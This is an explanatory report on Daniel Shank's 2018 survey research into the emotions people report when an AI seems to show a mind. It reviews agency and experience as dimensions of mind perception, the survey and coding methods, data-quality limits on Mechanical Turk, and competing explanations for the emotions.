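# Daniel Shank's research on people's emotions when they perceive a mind in artificial intelligence

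## The question and the idea of perceiving a mind

In 2018 the social psychologist Daniel Shank and his colleagues asked people in the United States to describe a real encounter with an artificial agent, their term for programs, devices, robots and bots that behave intelligently. They asked for encounters in which the agent had seemed to show some feature of a mind, such as planning, memory or pain. In *Feeling Our Way to Machine Minds*, Shank, Graves and colleagues (2019) drew on 266 usable accounts and found that most people said they felt emotions, from amazement to unease. They argue that these emotions are part of perceiving a mind in a machine, as people try to reconcile human-like behavior with what they know about programmed devices.

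Shank's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a master's degree in artificial intelligence and a doctorate in sociology, both from the University of Georgia, and later research posts in Alabama and Melbourne. He has taught psychology at Missouri University of Science and Technology since 2016. Much of his research concerns how people judge machines, especially morally. He works from the theory, described in Missouri S&T's *S&T researcher examines if AI have a mind of their own* (2020), that whether people perceive a mind in something determines what moral rights and responsibility they give it. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) summarize a study by Shank and Alyssa DeSanti in which people held AI systems morally responsible for violations such as racist parole decisions.

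### Mind perception

Psychologists use the term "mind perception" for judging that something has mental capacities, whether or not it has them. People do this with dogs, babies and objects. Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, mention a Japanese tradition that dolls and scissors develop minds after long use, so some owners hold a memorial ceremony before throwing them away. A psychologist can study who holds these ceremonies, for which objects and with what feelings, without deciding whether the objects have minds.

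Whether an AI has a mind is a question about the AI, and answering it would require a theory of what minds are and evidence about how the AI works. *Feeling Robots and Human Zombies* (Gray and Wegner, 2012) cites the philosopher John Searle for the view that artificial agents can never have genuine human mental capacities. Mind perception, however, is a fact about the observer. If one person thinks that a chatbot understands her and her brother thinks that it only autocompletes text, at most one of them is right about the chatbot, but researchers studying mind perception need both answers.

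Some philosophers do not sharply separate whether a machine has a mind from whether people perceive one in it. Alan Turing, on one common reading, proposed that a computer has a mind if an observer cannot tell that it is not human, and Daniel Dennett proposed that every mind is in the eye of the beholder. Shank's study does not depend on resolving this debate, because its evidence is about people.

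People can also perceive a mind in a machine without believing it has one. According to *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots*, people can treat a computer as if it were a person while saying outright that it is not. For example, someone can thank a voice assistant without contradicting their belief that it doesn't care about them. People may not even notice that they are attributing a mind, which makes the attribution hard to measure, as *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* points out.

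### Agency and experience

Most research on the subject since 2007 starts from a one-page paper, *Dimensions of Mind Perception*. In it, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked whether people see minds as differing only in degree or also in kind. Their online survey included 13 characters. Seven were living human forms: a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a sociable robot called Kismet.

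A respondent picked one survey and compared the characters in all 78 possible pairs. In the survey about pain, for example, the respondent said which character in each pair was more capable of feeling pain, and whether slightly or much more. There were 18 such surveys, one for each mental capacity, and six more on personal judgments such as which character the respondent liked better. The analysis used 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 volunteers who had found the site through links. Their average age was 30, and nearly two thirds were women.

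The researchers then worked out each character's average standing on each capacity and looked at which capacities went together. Characters that ranked high for fear also tended to rank high for hunger, for example, while a high rank for self-control said much less about hunger. A standard statistical technique, principal components analysis, reduces a table of such correlations to a few underlying scales. Here it produced two:

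- **Experience** is the perceived capacity to feel. It took in hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy.
- **Agency** is the perceived capacity to plan and act. It took in self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

An adult human scored high on both agency and experience, while God scored high on agency and low on experience. The robot Kismet showed a similar but less extreme pattern. According to Ladak and colleagues, respondents placed it between the chimpanzee and the five-year-old for agency, and at about the level of the dead woman for experience.

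An owner who says that a robot vacuum cleaner plans a route around the sofa, remembers where the stairs are and goes home to charge before its battery runs out is attributing agency to it. An owner who says that it hates the bathroom rug, or who feels sorry for it when it gets stuck under the bed, is attributing experience. People tend to be much more willing to attribute agency to machines than experience. When Ladak and colleagues had 975 Americans rate a range of entities from 0 to 100, the Roomba, a robot vacuum, averaged 4.86 for experience, barely above a dinner plate at 3.64. All 14 AI systems in the study, including the Roomba, averaged at least 21 for agency. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* offers a reason for the gap. People build machines to compute, plan and carry out tasks, so a machine with agency is still recognizably a machine, whereas people think the ability to feel is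 part of what sets humans apart.

The two dimensions also matter for morality. In the 2007 data, judgments of how much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22). Judgments of how painful it would be to harm the character correlated more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26). Kurt Gray, then a doctoral student, said in the Harvard Gazette article *What does it mean to have a mind* (2007) that beliefs about capital punishment, abortion and torture rest on perceptions of these dimensions. That is a large claim to base on correlations across 13 characters, but it explains why the paper attracted so many people who work on robots.

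### How many dimensions?

The division of mind perception into two dimensions is less secure than its popularity suggests. In the 2007 ratings, experience alone accounted for 88% of the variance, and agency added only 8%. Several capacities also loaded almost equally on both dimensions. Gray and colleagues report that consciousness, which many people would call the central feature of a mind, loaded 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency.

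In *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022) had each participant rate about 40 entities on every capacity in the study. They found a single scale, running from no mind to a highly developed one, but they used few capacities and say a longer list might change the result. In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) used 40 capacities and found three dimensions: body (hunger, pain), heart (pride, guilt) and mind (memory, seeing). In *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, Malle (2019) also found three dimensions, though somewhat different ones, and found five when people said which capacities they would want a robot to have.

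Part of the disagreement comes from what participants had to do. Each survey in the 2007 study asked participants to compare characters on one capacity. Weisman and colleagues mostly asked participants about many capacities of one character, such as a beetle or a robot. When they used the 2007 method, they also found agency and experience. They suggest that people may use agency and experience to compare kinds of beings, and the three-part scheme to think about what goes on inside a single being.

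Shank's research doesn't depend much on whether people perceive minds along exactly two dimensions. He and his colleagues used the two dimensions to decide what to ask about, with one survey on agency and another on experience. If the true number turned out to be one or three, the surveys would have divided the subject a little oddly, but people's accounts of what happened to them and how they felt would still be valid.

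### Why ask about real encounters

The 2007 survey introduced Kismet to respondents with a photograph and a few lines of text describing how it perceives social signals and responds with gaze, facial expression, posture and babbling. Ratings based on this material are partly ratings of the description. Ladak and colleagues used the same kind of materials and list this as a limitation of their study, since people might have answered differently after dealing with the real systems, several of which they barely knew. They cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues that offers some evidence that contact matters. In that study, people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing just three short prompts with its replies.

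Rating scales also don't record the respondent's own emotions. A respondent can report that a robot is slightly more capable of joy than a frog, but not that the robot startled her. The question in the 2007 survey that came closest to emotion was which of two characters would be more painful to harm, but it concerned an imagined act. If emotion is part of how people come to see a mind in a machine, a questionnaire that collects only their final judgments will miss it.

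Experiments that use invented scenarios cannot show which machines people perceive as having minds in ordinary life, or what those machines were doing at the time. An experimenter who writes a story about a robot that begs for its life has already chosen the machine, what it does and which feature of a mind to study. Making these choices in advance is also why experiments are good at isolating causes.

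Shank and his colleagues used open questions to ask people about particular events. Guzman also used open questions in *Ontological Boundaries Between Humans and Computers and the Implications for Human-Machine Communication*, interviewing 73 American adults about how they tell humans apart from voice assistants and writing software. Shank and Gott (2019) present their data in *People's self-reported encounters of Perceiving Mind in Artificial Intelligence*. They counted an encounter if it had happened to the participant, a friend or a family member, or if the participant had witnessed it. Participants chose the machine, the event and what to tell about it.

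Relying on people's memories has drawbacks. People forget, and they remember good stories better than dull ones. Someone asked for a time when a machine seemed to have a mind will also leave out the many times when it did not, so we cannot tell from the accounts how often such encounters happen.

### The AI of 2018

The surveys ran in April and July 2018 and covered the machines of that time. Shank and Gott sorted them into smart assistants, game AIs, customer service systems, bots, smart devices, robots and other machines, software, and a category for everything else. A typical encounter might involve asking Alexa or Siri a question, playing against a computer opponent, or trying to get past an automated agent on a company's phone line. In 2020, a Missouri S&T article on Shank's work still gave everyday examples of AI such as adding soda to a shopping list through Alexa, driving with Google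 Maps and putting filters on Snapchat pictures.

Chatbots built on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it, were not yet in common use. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A voice assistant in 2018 could play music, set a timer, answer a factual question and tell a joke, probably one written by someone at the company. It could not hold a long conversation on whatever subject its owner chose. People expected little of it, so they may have been more likely than people today to be surprised when it did something that seemed thoughtful.

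Although ChatGPT can talk fluently, participants in a study that Ladak and colleagues published in 2025 judged it about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. They rated its agency around the middle of the 14 AI systems in the study. A national survey that the paper cites, however, found that 10% of Americans believed ChatGPT was sentient. Shank and Gott's data soon became what they had offered it as, a "historical reference point" for the encounters in which people perceived a mind in AI in 2018.

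## How the encounters were collected, coded and rated

### Recruiting on Mechanical Turk

Shank and Gott recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people did small online jobs for pay. Workers there labeled data, transcribed audio and answered surveys, often for a few cents a task, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). The first survey ran on 13 April 2018 and the second on 16 July. Each survey's advertisement stated its topic, so people who already had a story to tell may have been more likely to click on it.

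Workers had to be in the United States and to have completed at least 100 tasks, with at least 90% of their work approved by the requesters who commissioned it. The approval rule probably excluded very few people. *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* cites research from 2019 in which almost all workers had approval rates of 95% or more, possibly because requesters rarely reject work.

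The location rule was also unreliable, especially in 2018. Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020), in *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, checked the internet addresses of respondents to their own past surveys, all meant for Americans. In the summer and fall of 2018, about 20% of respondents came from a foreign address or through a server that hid where they were. In one survey that August, they found low-quality data from 2.8% of ordinary respondents, 23.9% of those hiding their location and 32% of those with an openly foreign address.

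*Data contamination on MTurk* (Ryan, 2018) describes an experiment from mid-July 2018, about when the second survey ran. At least 9.38% of its 1,097 responses were fraudulent. A suspicious number came from respondents who said they were 30-year-old men and summed up the study as "good" or "nice". One respondent, asked what they liked about a fictional politician named Mike Harper, pasted text from the Wikipedia page of a different Mike Harper.

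Ryan caught many of these people because the experiment asked them to write something. Shank and Gott asked for a whole anecdote and threw out incoherent answers before counting, so crude fakes would probably have been excluded. They don't report how many answers they threw out. A fluent invented story could still have passed, since nobody could check whether the events had happened.

The final sample had 135 men, 129 women and two people who did not report a gender. Their average age was 34.7, and 70.7% were white. As Kennedy and colleagues point out, Mechanical Turk samples do not represent any particular population, so a percentage from these surveys is not an estimate for Americans in general. The surveys also can no longer be repeated exactly, because Amazon Mechanical Turk shut permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026).

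### The definitions and the choice of prompt

Participants read a definition of "artificial agent" twice, once while choosing a prompt and again while answering it. The definition covered any computer, computer program, device, app, machine, robot, bot or sim that met at least one of four conditions:

- it behaves in ways that people would consider intelligent in a human
- it learns or changes in response to new information or surroundings
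- it generalizes from limited information to make decisions
- it connects people, information or other agents that had no connection before.

This is very broad, and the last condition could cover a dating site. Participants also read that a "personal interaction" could be a friend's or relative's.

Each survey then offered four prompts in random order, and the participant picked one. All eight prompts began "Describe a personal interaction with an Artificial Agent where it" and ended as follows.

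| Survey | Ending of the prompt | Usable responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | seemed to make sophisticated decisions or plan | 20 |
| 1 | appeared to act on its own memory of the past | 30 |
| 1 | was in control of resources, information, or an outcome | 46 |
| 1 | did something unexpected or surprising | 63 |
| 2 | seemed to experience pain, pleasure, or distress | 14 |
| 2 | seemed to express its own desires or beliefs | 21 |
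| 2 | had human-like physical features | 22 |
| 2 | was mistaken for a human | 50 |

Survey 1 was about agency and survey 2 about experience. In each, Shank and Gott took the first two prompts from standard measures of that dimension. The other two prompts describe situations that tend to make people perceive more agency or experience but are not in the measures. For example, a machine can have a human-like face without seeming to feel anything.

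Only 85 of the 266 usable responses answered a prompt from the standard measures, and 14 answered the prompt about pain, pleasure or distress, which comes closest to what psychologists mean by experience. The researchers counted the responses after removing unsuitable answers, so the counts reflect what the coders kept as well as what people chose. Even so, most of the dataset consists of stories about machines that surprised someone, controlled something, looked human or passed for human.

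### Why the label matters

Shank later measured how strongly people feel about the names of technologies alone. Shank, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Software Program, Bot, or Artificial Intelligence?*, had Mechanical Turk workers rate 25 general terms on three scales from −4 to +4: bad to good, powerless to powerful, and inactive to active. The researchers dropped seven of the original 66 raters because their answers were all close to zero.

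On the scale from bad to good, "a computer" averaged 2.061, "an artificial intelligence" 1.126 and "a bot" −0.376, the only negative score in the set. People might call the same program a chat bot, a chat AI or chat software. Terms for autonomous or intelligent technology averaged 0.961, compared with 1.595 for traditional terms such as "laptop" and "website". Raters also thought the advanced technologies acted on their own and with apparent intention more often (2.295 compared with 1.436, on a scale from 0 to 4). A researcher who asks about "an AI" instead of "a computer" may therefore change both people's feelings and the mind they perceive, which the 2018 surveys were meant to explore.

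The 25 rated terms did not include "artificial agent", but they did include seven of the eight things named in its definition. Two of these, "a bot" and "a computer", had ratings nearly two and a half points apart. Two participants could therefore read the same definition and start from quite different feelings, depending on which word they focused on. Because only 59 people rated the terms, and they disagreed a lot, especially about bots, the exact scores are less reliable than the overall pattern.

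Experiments on wording give mixed results. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, randomly gave 397 people one of ten terms for a decision-making system, and the term changed how complex the system seemed. In their second study, with 622 people, the term also affected trust. But Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 718 people read about AI in either human-like or plainer language, and the two groups hardly differed in their views on matters such as responsibility for harm, human control and the replacement of workers. Another 97 people changed their views after reading warnings about AI's dangers, so the method could detect a shift.

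The two results are compatible. Langer's participants in the first study were given only the term, whereas Hou's read several pages and answered questions about AI in general. The 2018 participants were somewhere in between, because they had a real machine in mind, but only after a definition had prompted them to think of one. Everyone saw the same definition, so it cannot explain why participants' accounts differed, but it could have influenced which machines they all thought of.

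### From 310 responses to 266

After setting aside incoherent answers, Shank and Gott had 183 responses from the first survey and 127 from the second. Three student coders then read all 310. One was an author of the main paper, and the researchers had hired the other two just for the coding. The coders practiced on test cases, met with the team to check that they understood the instructions the same way, and then worked separately.

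Each coder scored every response from 0 to 5 on whether it contained an artificial agent, whether it described a personal interaction, and whether it answered the survey's prompts. A story about digital technology that clearly wasn't AI would get a middling score on the first of these, and an event that had affected the writer only second-hand would get a middling score on the second.

Coders were to recommend including a response if it scored high (4 or 5) on all three questions, and excluding it if it scored low (0 or 1) on any of them. For anything in between, they used their judgment and could answer "unsure".

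The coders agreed on 83.9% of the responses. Shank and Gott counted the coders as agreeing if all three made the same recommendation, or if two did and the third was unsure. Two more authors, a student and a professor, read the remaining 16.1%, and the majority of the five usually decided. The two authors discussed the few ties. The process removed 24 responses from the first survey and 20 from the second, leaving 159 and 107.

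The 83.9% agreement rate is less impressive than it looks because most responses were good enough to keep, so the coders would often have agreed by chance. If three coders had each included 86% of responses at random, matching the share that was kept, they would have agreed unanimously about 63% of the time. This estimate is calculated from the published counts, does not appear in the article, and ignores "unsure". The real coders did clearly better. The procedure removed only 44 responses, so mistakes at this stage probably did not change the dataset much.

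### Coding emotions, machines and situations

The coding of the stories' content had fewer safeguards. One coder listed every emotion and expression of feeling that the person dealing with the machine had shown, including feelings the coder thought a story implied but the writer hadn't named. For instance, if someone wrote that they had yelled at an automated phone line and hung up, a coder could reasonably put down either "anger" or "frustration", which are different emotions.

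Leaving out implied feelings would have been worse, since people often tell a story without naming what they felt. But only one person made the list, so it is unknown how often a second reader would have chosen the same words. When a story was about a friend or relative, the coder also relied on someone else's account of that person's feelings. The emotional findings in the companion paper depend on this list.

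The researchers did test whether coders agreed on the types of machine. A second coder found 76 types in the responses. When three others tried to sort the responses into these types, they agreed less than half the time, largely because the types overlapped. For example, a computer opponent on a phone is both a game AI and something on a device. The second coder then merged the 76 types into the eight broad categories in the published data and assigned every response to one of them. Merging removed many of the overlaps, but Shank and Gott report no new agreement figure for the eight categories.

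A third coder described the situation in each story with yes-or-no labels, and more than one could apply. The coder marked whether the person was testing or playing around with the AI, was interrupted by it, wanted entertainment, or was doing a personal task, a routine or a business transaction. The coder used two more labels to record whether the AI had succeeded or failed at a task.

A fourth coder judged how well each story fitted each of the eight prompts, without knowing which prompt the participant had chosen. This is a useful check because a person who picks the prompt about memory may tell a story mostly about surprise.

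### How much mind did people perceive?

After writing their accounts, participants gave the machine a name, and the survey software inserted it into the later questions. Someone who had written about Alexa would then rate statements such as "Alexa has intentions". Participants rated 16 statements about the machine's mind from 1 to 5, seven on agency and nine on experience. The table gives the averages for some of them.

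| Statement about the AI | Survey 1 | Survey 2 |
|---|---|---|
| has a mind of its own | 2.26 | 2.53 |
| can plan actions | 3.29 | 3.42 |
| can act in order to meet its goals | 3.21 | 3.62 |
| can remember the past | 3.18 | 3.11 |
| can recognize emotion | 1.90 | 2.68 |
| has a personality | 2.15 | 3.25 |
| has desires | 1.68 | 2.29 |
| can experience emotional pain or pleasure | 1.48 | 1.92 |

Every participant had just described what the researchers called a minded AI, but the average rating for "has a mind of its own" was below the midpoint of 3 in both surveys. The prompts partly explain this. Several asked participants only to describe how the machine had "seemed" or "appeared", which a person can do without believing that it has a mind. Others, such as the one about controlling resources, did not require anything like a mind. Participants also disagreed a lot. The standard deviation,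 a measure of how widely answers spread around their average, was about 1.4 in both surveys, which is large for a scale from 1 to 5.

Participants gave higher ratings to some specific abilities. Planning, pursuing goals and remembering all averaged above 3 in both surveys. Ratings of emotional pain or pleasure stayed near the bottom of the scale, even in the survey on experience.

The largest gap between the surveys was for personality, at 1.10 points. Dividing it by the pooled standard deviation of the two groups, about 1.31, puts it on a scale that allows comparison with other studies:

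(3.25 − 2.15) / 1.31 ≈ 0.84

This figure is calculated from Shank and Gott's averages and standard deviations; they do not report it themselves. Psychologists usually consider anything above 0.8 a large difference. The gap was 0.44 points for emotional pain or pleasure and only 0.13 for planning.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 3, how surprising the machine's behavior was and how surprised they initially were by the event. The behavior averaged 2.09 in the first survey and 2.18 in the second, and initial surprise averaged 2.17 and 2.33. Only the first survey had a prompt about surprise, and 63 of its 159 usable responses were to that prompt, but its participants reported no more surprise than those in the second. Encounters in which a machine seems to have feelings or passes for human may be surprising enough without a prompt about surprise.

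### Why the prompts may not explain the gaps

The second survey, which asked about experience, had the higher average on 15 of the 16 statements, including those about planning and pursuing goals. The first survey was higher only on memory, by 0.07 points. If the prompts had simply raised ratings on the dimension they asked about, the first survey should have scored higher on agency.

The two surveys also reached different groups of workers three months apart, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to either survey. The July group may have been more inclined to see minds in machines, or may have included more careless respondents.

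Participants also chose their own prompts and stories. Someone who picks "was mistaken for a human" is probably thinking of a talkative machine, which is likely to get a higher rating for personality regardless of the survey questions. If so, the prompts mainly affected which machines people described, and may not have changed how anyone saw a given machine.

The order of the questions is a further complication, because participants were asked whether anything in the incident was morally wrong, and who or what was the source of the wrong, before they rated the machine's mind. Judgments of mind and morality tend to go together. Shank and DeSanti (2018), in *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, found that people who perceived more mind in an AI also judged its actions as more intentional and more wrong. In an experiment in *It's the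 AI's fault, not mine*, people led to perceive more mind in an AI held it more responsible, although the effect was small and the evidence for it was weak (p = 0.04 on a one-tailed test).

The two studies make it plausible that thinking about blame would influence later ratings of mind, though neither shows that moral questions raise those ratings. Both surveys asked their questions in the same order, so the order alone cannot have produced the gaps. It could have contributed if one set of stories contained more wrongdoing than the other.

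Assigning the prompts at random would have removed some of these doubts, but many people in 2018 had probably never encountered a machine that seemed to be in pain. Participants assigned to describe one without having had that experience would have had to give up or invent an encounter.

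## Which emotions people reported and how the authors explain them

Most participants reported their own emotions when they described an encounter with an AI that seemed to have a mind. Shank and colleagues found this pattern across a wide range of situations. The emotions they list are surprise, amazement, happiness, disappointment, amusement, unease and confusion.

Participants mostly volunteered these feelings, since neither the prompts nor the open questions that followed asked how they had felt. However, the prompt about something "unexpected or surprising" practically invites people to mention surprise. The coder also listed implied feelings, so some people counted as reporting an emotion never named one.

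Surprise, amazement and disappointment depend on what a person expected, and confusion often means that an event doesn't fit any idea the person had. Happiness and amusement don't require an expectation. None of the seven emotions is a feeling on the machine's behalf, such as pity or guilt, perhaps because few of the usable accounts answered the prompt about a machine in pain, pleasure or distress.

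### What the machines were doing

Shank and colleagues often found emotions in accounts of AIs that produced extraordinary outcomes, filled crucial social roles or acted like humans.

People judge an outcome against what they think an AI can do. They may be amazed or happy if it does much better, and disappointed if it does much worse. Shank and Gott's dataset records whether the AI succeeded or failed at a task, so researchers can check whether happiness goes with success and disappointment with failure. A strong match would suggest that people were partly reacting to whether they got what they wanted, which doesn't require perceiving a mind.

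When a machine takes on a social role, a job people expect a person to do, they may expect as much from it as from a person. *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds* (Baker, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people worked with a robot in a hazardous-materials exercise. They moved among simulated victims and radioed reports on the victims' medical condition to a remote operator. The robot could not perceive its surroundings, so the human partner had to do all the observing. Participants found the robot less trustworthy and less able to communicate than a human partner, and Baker and colleagues infer that they were disappointed. Few people would hold the same limits against a robot vacuum cleaner. In Shank's later research, according to Missouri S&T, accepting AI systems in social roles led people to perceive more mind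 in them and to react more emotionally.

People can also react when a machine they expected to be mechanical acts like a human. Scott, Niess and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Mind?*, showed some participants a video in which an Alexa speaker asks a user whether getting a tattoo hurt, claims to have a tattoo of the Amazon logo and compliments the user's personality. The people in the video laugh. Similar behavior can annoy people when the subject is serious. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, one user of a chatbot for coping with stress called its mimicked empathy annoying, while another found its message "kind" despite knowing it was automated.

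These triggers overlap. For example, an automated phone agent that a caller takes for a human is both acting like a human and filling a social role. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that a machine could cause mental conflict when it takes over a role usually reserved for humans, behaves unpredictably, or performs surprisingly well or badly. In every case, the machine does something that does not fit the person's idea of it.

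### The clash between device and mind

Shank and colleagues' argument that emotions are part of mind perception runs as follows:

1. A person thinks of the machine as a programmed electronic device.
2. The machine does something that the person associates with a human-like mind.
3. The two ideas conflict, because people do not normally think of programmed devices as having minds.
4. The person feels emotion while trying to reconcile them.

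Shank told Missouri S&T that in these encounters people "emotionally process the gap between nonhuman technologies and having a mind".

*Parental Acceptance of Children's Storytelling Robots* gives an example from outside the 2018 surveys. Parents know the robot as a machine that tells stories. When it suddenly starts talking without being asked, perhaps only because of a bug, it seems able to act on its own and do something unknown, which parents find creepy. The paper attributes their reaction to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting ideas.

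A person can reconcile the ideas in different ways. A parent might decide that the robot has more of a mind than she thought, or that it has a fault, or she might remain confused. This could help explain why people reported such different emotions. However, the explanation fits amusement, unease and disappointment equally well, so it does not predict which a given person will feel.

Psychologists also disagree about whether people first see a machine as human-like or as a device. Baker and colleagues describe a common view that people readily treat machines as human-like and correct themselves only with further thought. They also cite a study in which people who answered quickly drew sharper distinctions between humans and machines than people who took longer, which suggests that some people first see a device. The order could affect the emotion. Someone who first sees a device might be amazed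 when it seems to have a mind, while someone who first sees a mind might be disappointed when they remember that it is a device.

Shank and colleagues' explanation fits either order, since both bring the two ideas together. The 2018 accounts probably include both orders. Fifty people chose the prompt about a machine that "was mistaken for a human", and anyone who makes that mistake thinks they are dealing with a human before finding out it is a machine.

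### Do people hold both ideas at once?

The explanation requires one person to have two conflicting ideas about the same machine. A survey of 100 people that Scott and colleagues completed before ChatGPT came out suggests that both ideas were common. They recruited participants on Mechanical Turk and showed each of them a short video of Alexa, a robot vacuum cleaner or GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Participants then rated how conscious the machine was, from 0 to 10. Scott and colleagues counted a rating of 0 or 1 as seeing no consciousness, and the other 63 people saw at least some. When asked whether it "feels like something" to be the machine, 30 people answered "definitely not" and 27 answered "definitely yes".

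The researchers grouped participants' written answers by theme and identified five tensions:

- denial and speculation, or whether a conscious machine is possible at all
- thinking and feeling, or which of them matters more for consciousness
- interaction and experience, or whether responding to the world is enough without any inner awareness
- control and independence, or whether machines can ever do more than people make them do
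- rigidity and spontaneity, or whether a conscious machine would follow its rules or break them.

The tensions over control and rigidity most resemble the clash that Shank and colleagues describe. Some participants thought machine consciousness would always depend on human programming, while others said a conscious machine would think for itself or make small mistakes.

However, these are mostly disagreements between participants. A person who is sure that Alexa only follows its programming and a person who is sure that it is conscious may both feel no conflict. The survey therefore shows that participants expressed both ideas, but it does not establish that individuals felt a conflict between them.

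Some answers come closer to that. One participant rated Alexa's consciousness at 0 but then imagined what would follow if it did appear conscious. This person wrote that it could build "better, fuller relationships with humans" and guide humanity, but that it could also develop hatred and prejudice, and that the idea was creepy. These mixed feelings resemble the range of emotions in the 2018 accounts, but they are about an imagined machine, while Shank's participants described events that they said had happened. Many of Scott's participants wrote only a word or two, and about a third described no risks from machines that appear conscious.

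### Does the mind or the feeling come first?

Even if the clash is real, perceiving a mind could cause the emotion, the emotion could help cause that perception, or the event could cause the emotion whether or not people perceive a mind.

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) cite the 2019 study for the claim that mind perception "provokes user emotions such as happiness and unease". They connect this mixture of emotions with other research in which people had ambivalent attitudes toward robots they perceived as having minds.

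"Provokes" is stronger than the 2019 claim that emotions occur "as part of mind perception". Shank is an author of both papers, but the 2018 surveys cannot support the stronger claim. Someone who feels uneasy because a robot seems to be in pain could write the same account as someone whose unease about a robot leads them to wonder whether it is in pain.

An older theory suggests that something like confusion may come before people perceive a mind in a machine. In *On seeing human* (2007), Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo propose that people see human traits in nonhuman things partly because they want to explain and understand their behavior. *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization* explains how this could work. People like to predict what is around them, so a machine that behaves unpredictably creates tension. If they think of it as having goals and intentions, they can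 predict it better, and the tension eases.

Baker and colleagues tested a related idea in two experiments. In the first, 122 Mechanical Turk workers wrote several sentences about either why someone might believe in God or why someone might not. The researchers hoped that arguing against a common belief would cause mental conflict. Participants then watched a 34-second video of an actress who appeared to interact with a robot, and answered questions about the robot's mind and how conflicted they felt. In both experiments, people who felt more conflict attributed more mind to the robot.

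This fits the idea that an uncomfortable state of mind helps people perceive a mind in a machine. But the link is a correlation, and seeing a mind in the robot could equally have caused the conflict. In the hazardous-materials exercise, people who felt more conflict after working with the robot attributed fewer intentions to computers. Baker and colleagues suggest this was because the robot's limits were too obvious. The questionnaire in that study measured conflict with statements such as "I was always certain about my responses". That kind of doubt may be similar to confusion, but it is very different from happiness or amazement.

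The emotions may also have little to do with perceiving a mind. In their 2020 study of names for technology, Shank and colleagues point out that people can respond socially to a technology, and form feelings about it, without attributing a mind to it. Broken expectations may be enough to cause unease. *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking* describes a theory that people expect a robot that looks human to behave like one, and find it eerie when it moves mechanically. According to the review, a human who moves like a robot, such as a performer painted gold, may break expectations in a similar way. People know that the performer has a mind, so any eeriness they feel cannot come from discovering a mind in a machine.

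Shank and Gott's data could help show whether the emotions depend on perceiving a mind, because participants differed widely in how much mind they attributed to their machines. If unease came only from the event, it should be about as common among people who gave low mind ratings as among those who gave high ones. A link between unease and high ratings would still not show whether the unease or the perception of a mind came first, because participants described their feelings and rated the machine's mind in one sitting after the encounter.

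### How much did the prompts shape the answers?

The prompt about something "unexpected or surprising" drew 63 of the 266 accounts, almost a quarter, which is enough to affect the finding that most people reported emotions. That majority could be as small as 134 people. If it was, and all 63 people who answered this prompt reported an emotion, then only 71 of the other 203 (35%) did. This is the worst case, and the real majority may have been much larger.

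One reply is that participants in the second survey, which did not include this prompt, reported slightly more initial surprise than those in the first. Shank and colleagues' explanation would also lead us to expect more surprise in the second survey, because it was about experience, which people find harder than agency to reconcile with their idea of a machine.

The difference is only 0.16 points on a scale from 1 to 3, though, or about 0.24 pooled standard deviations (SD ≈ 0.68). A standard t-test on the published figures gives t ≈ 1.9, close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. A simpler explanation is also that nearly half of the accounts in the second survey were responses to the prompt about a machine that someone mistook for a human, and discovering such a mistake is surprising whether or not the machine seems to feel anything.

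The variety of emotions is a better reply, because participants who were only echoing the word "surprising" would have had no reason to mention amusement or unease. But surprise often comes mixed with other feelings. *Information Theoretic Characterization of Uncertainty Distinguishes Surprise From Accuracy Signals* lists joy, disappointment, disgust, horror, anger, awe and fear. A request for a surprising event could therefore also bring in stories of happiness, disappointment and unease.

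People remember striking events better than dull ones, so they were probably more likely to report emotional stories under every prompt. But how often something happens may also affect what people report. In a similar survey about moral wrongs by AI, Shank and Gott found that 31% of respondents described an AI exposing personal information and 20% described one exposing people to undesirable content, such as nudity or profanity (*Exposed by AIs!*, 2020). They suggest that these stories were prominent because such things happen often on personal and home devices.

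The lack of a comparison group is harder to answer. Nobody in the 2018 surveys was asked to describe ordinary AI use, and Shank told Missouri S&T that not every use of these technologies makes people see a mind. Researchers could randomly assign people to describe either a time when a voice assistant seemed to have a mind or a routine request to the same assistant. If happiness and disappointment were equally common in both groups, they would probably depend more on whether the assistant worked than on whether it seemed to have a mind. If amazement and unease were much more common when the assistant seemed to have a mind, that would support Shank and colleagues' explanation, although a routine request is also less surprising. A third group could describe a time when the assistant did something surprising that did not suggest a mind, such as switching itself off during a song.

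## Later experiments on agency, experience and unease

The 2018 surveys could not show whether perceived agency and perceived experience provoke different emotions, because different people wrote about each and described different machines. Researchers can separate the two by showing similar people the same machine and changing only what it seems able to do. Gray and Wegner had tried this on a small scale six years before Shank's surveys, and Shank later joined a much larger attempt.

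### The computer that could feel hunger

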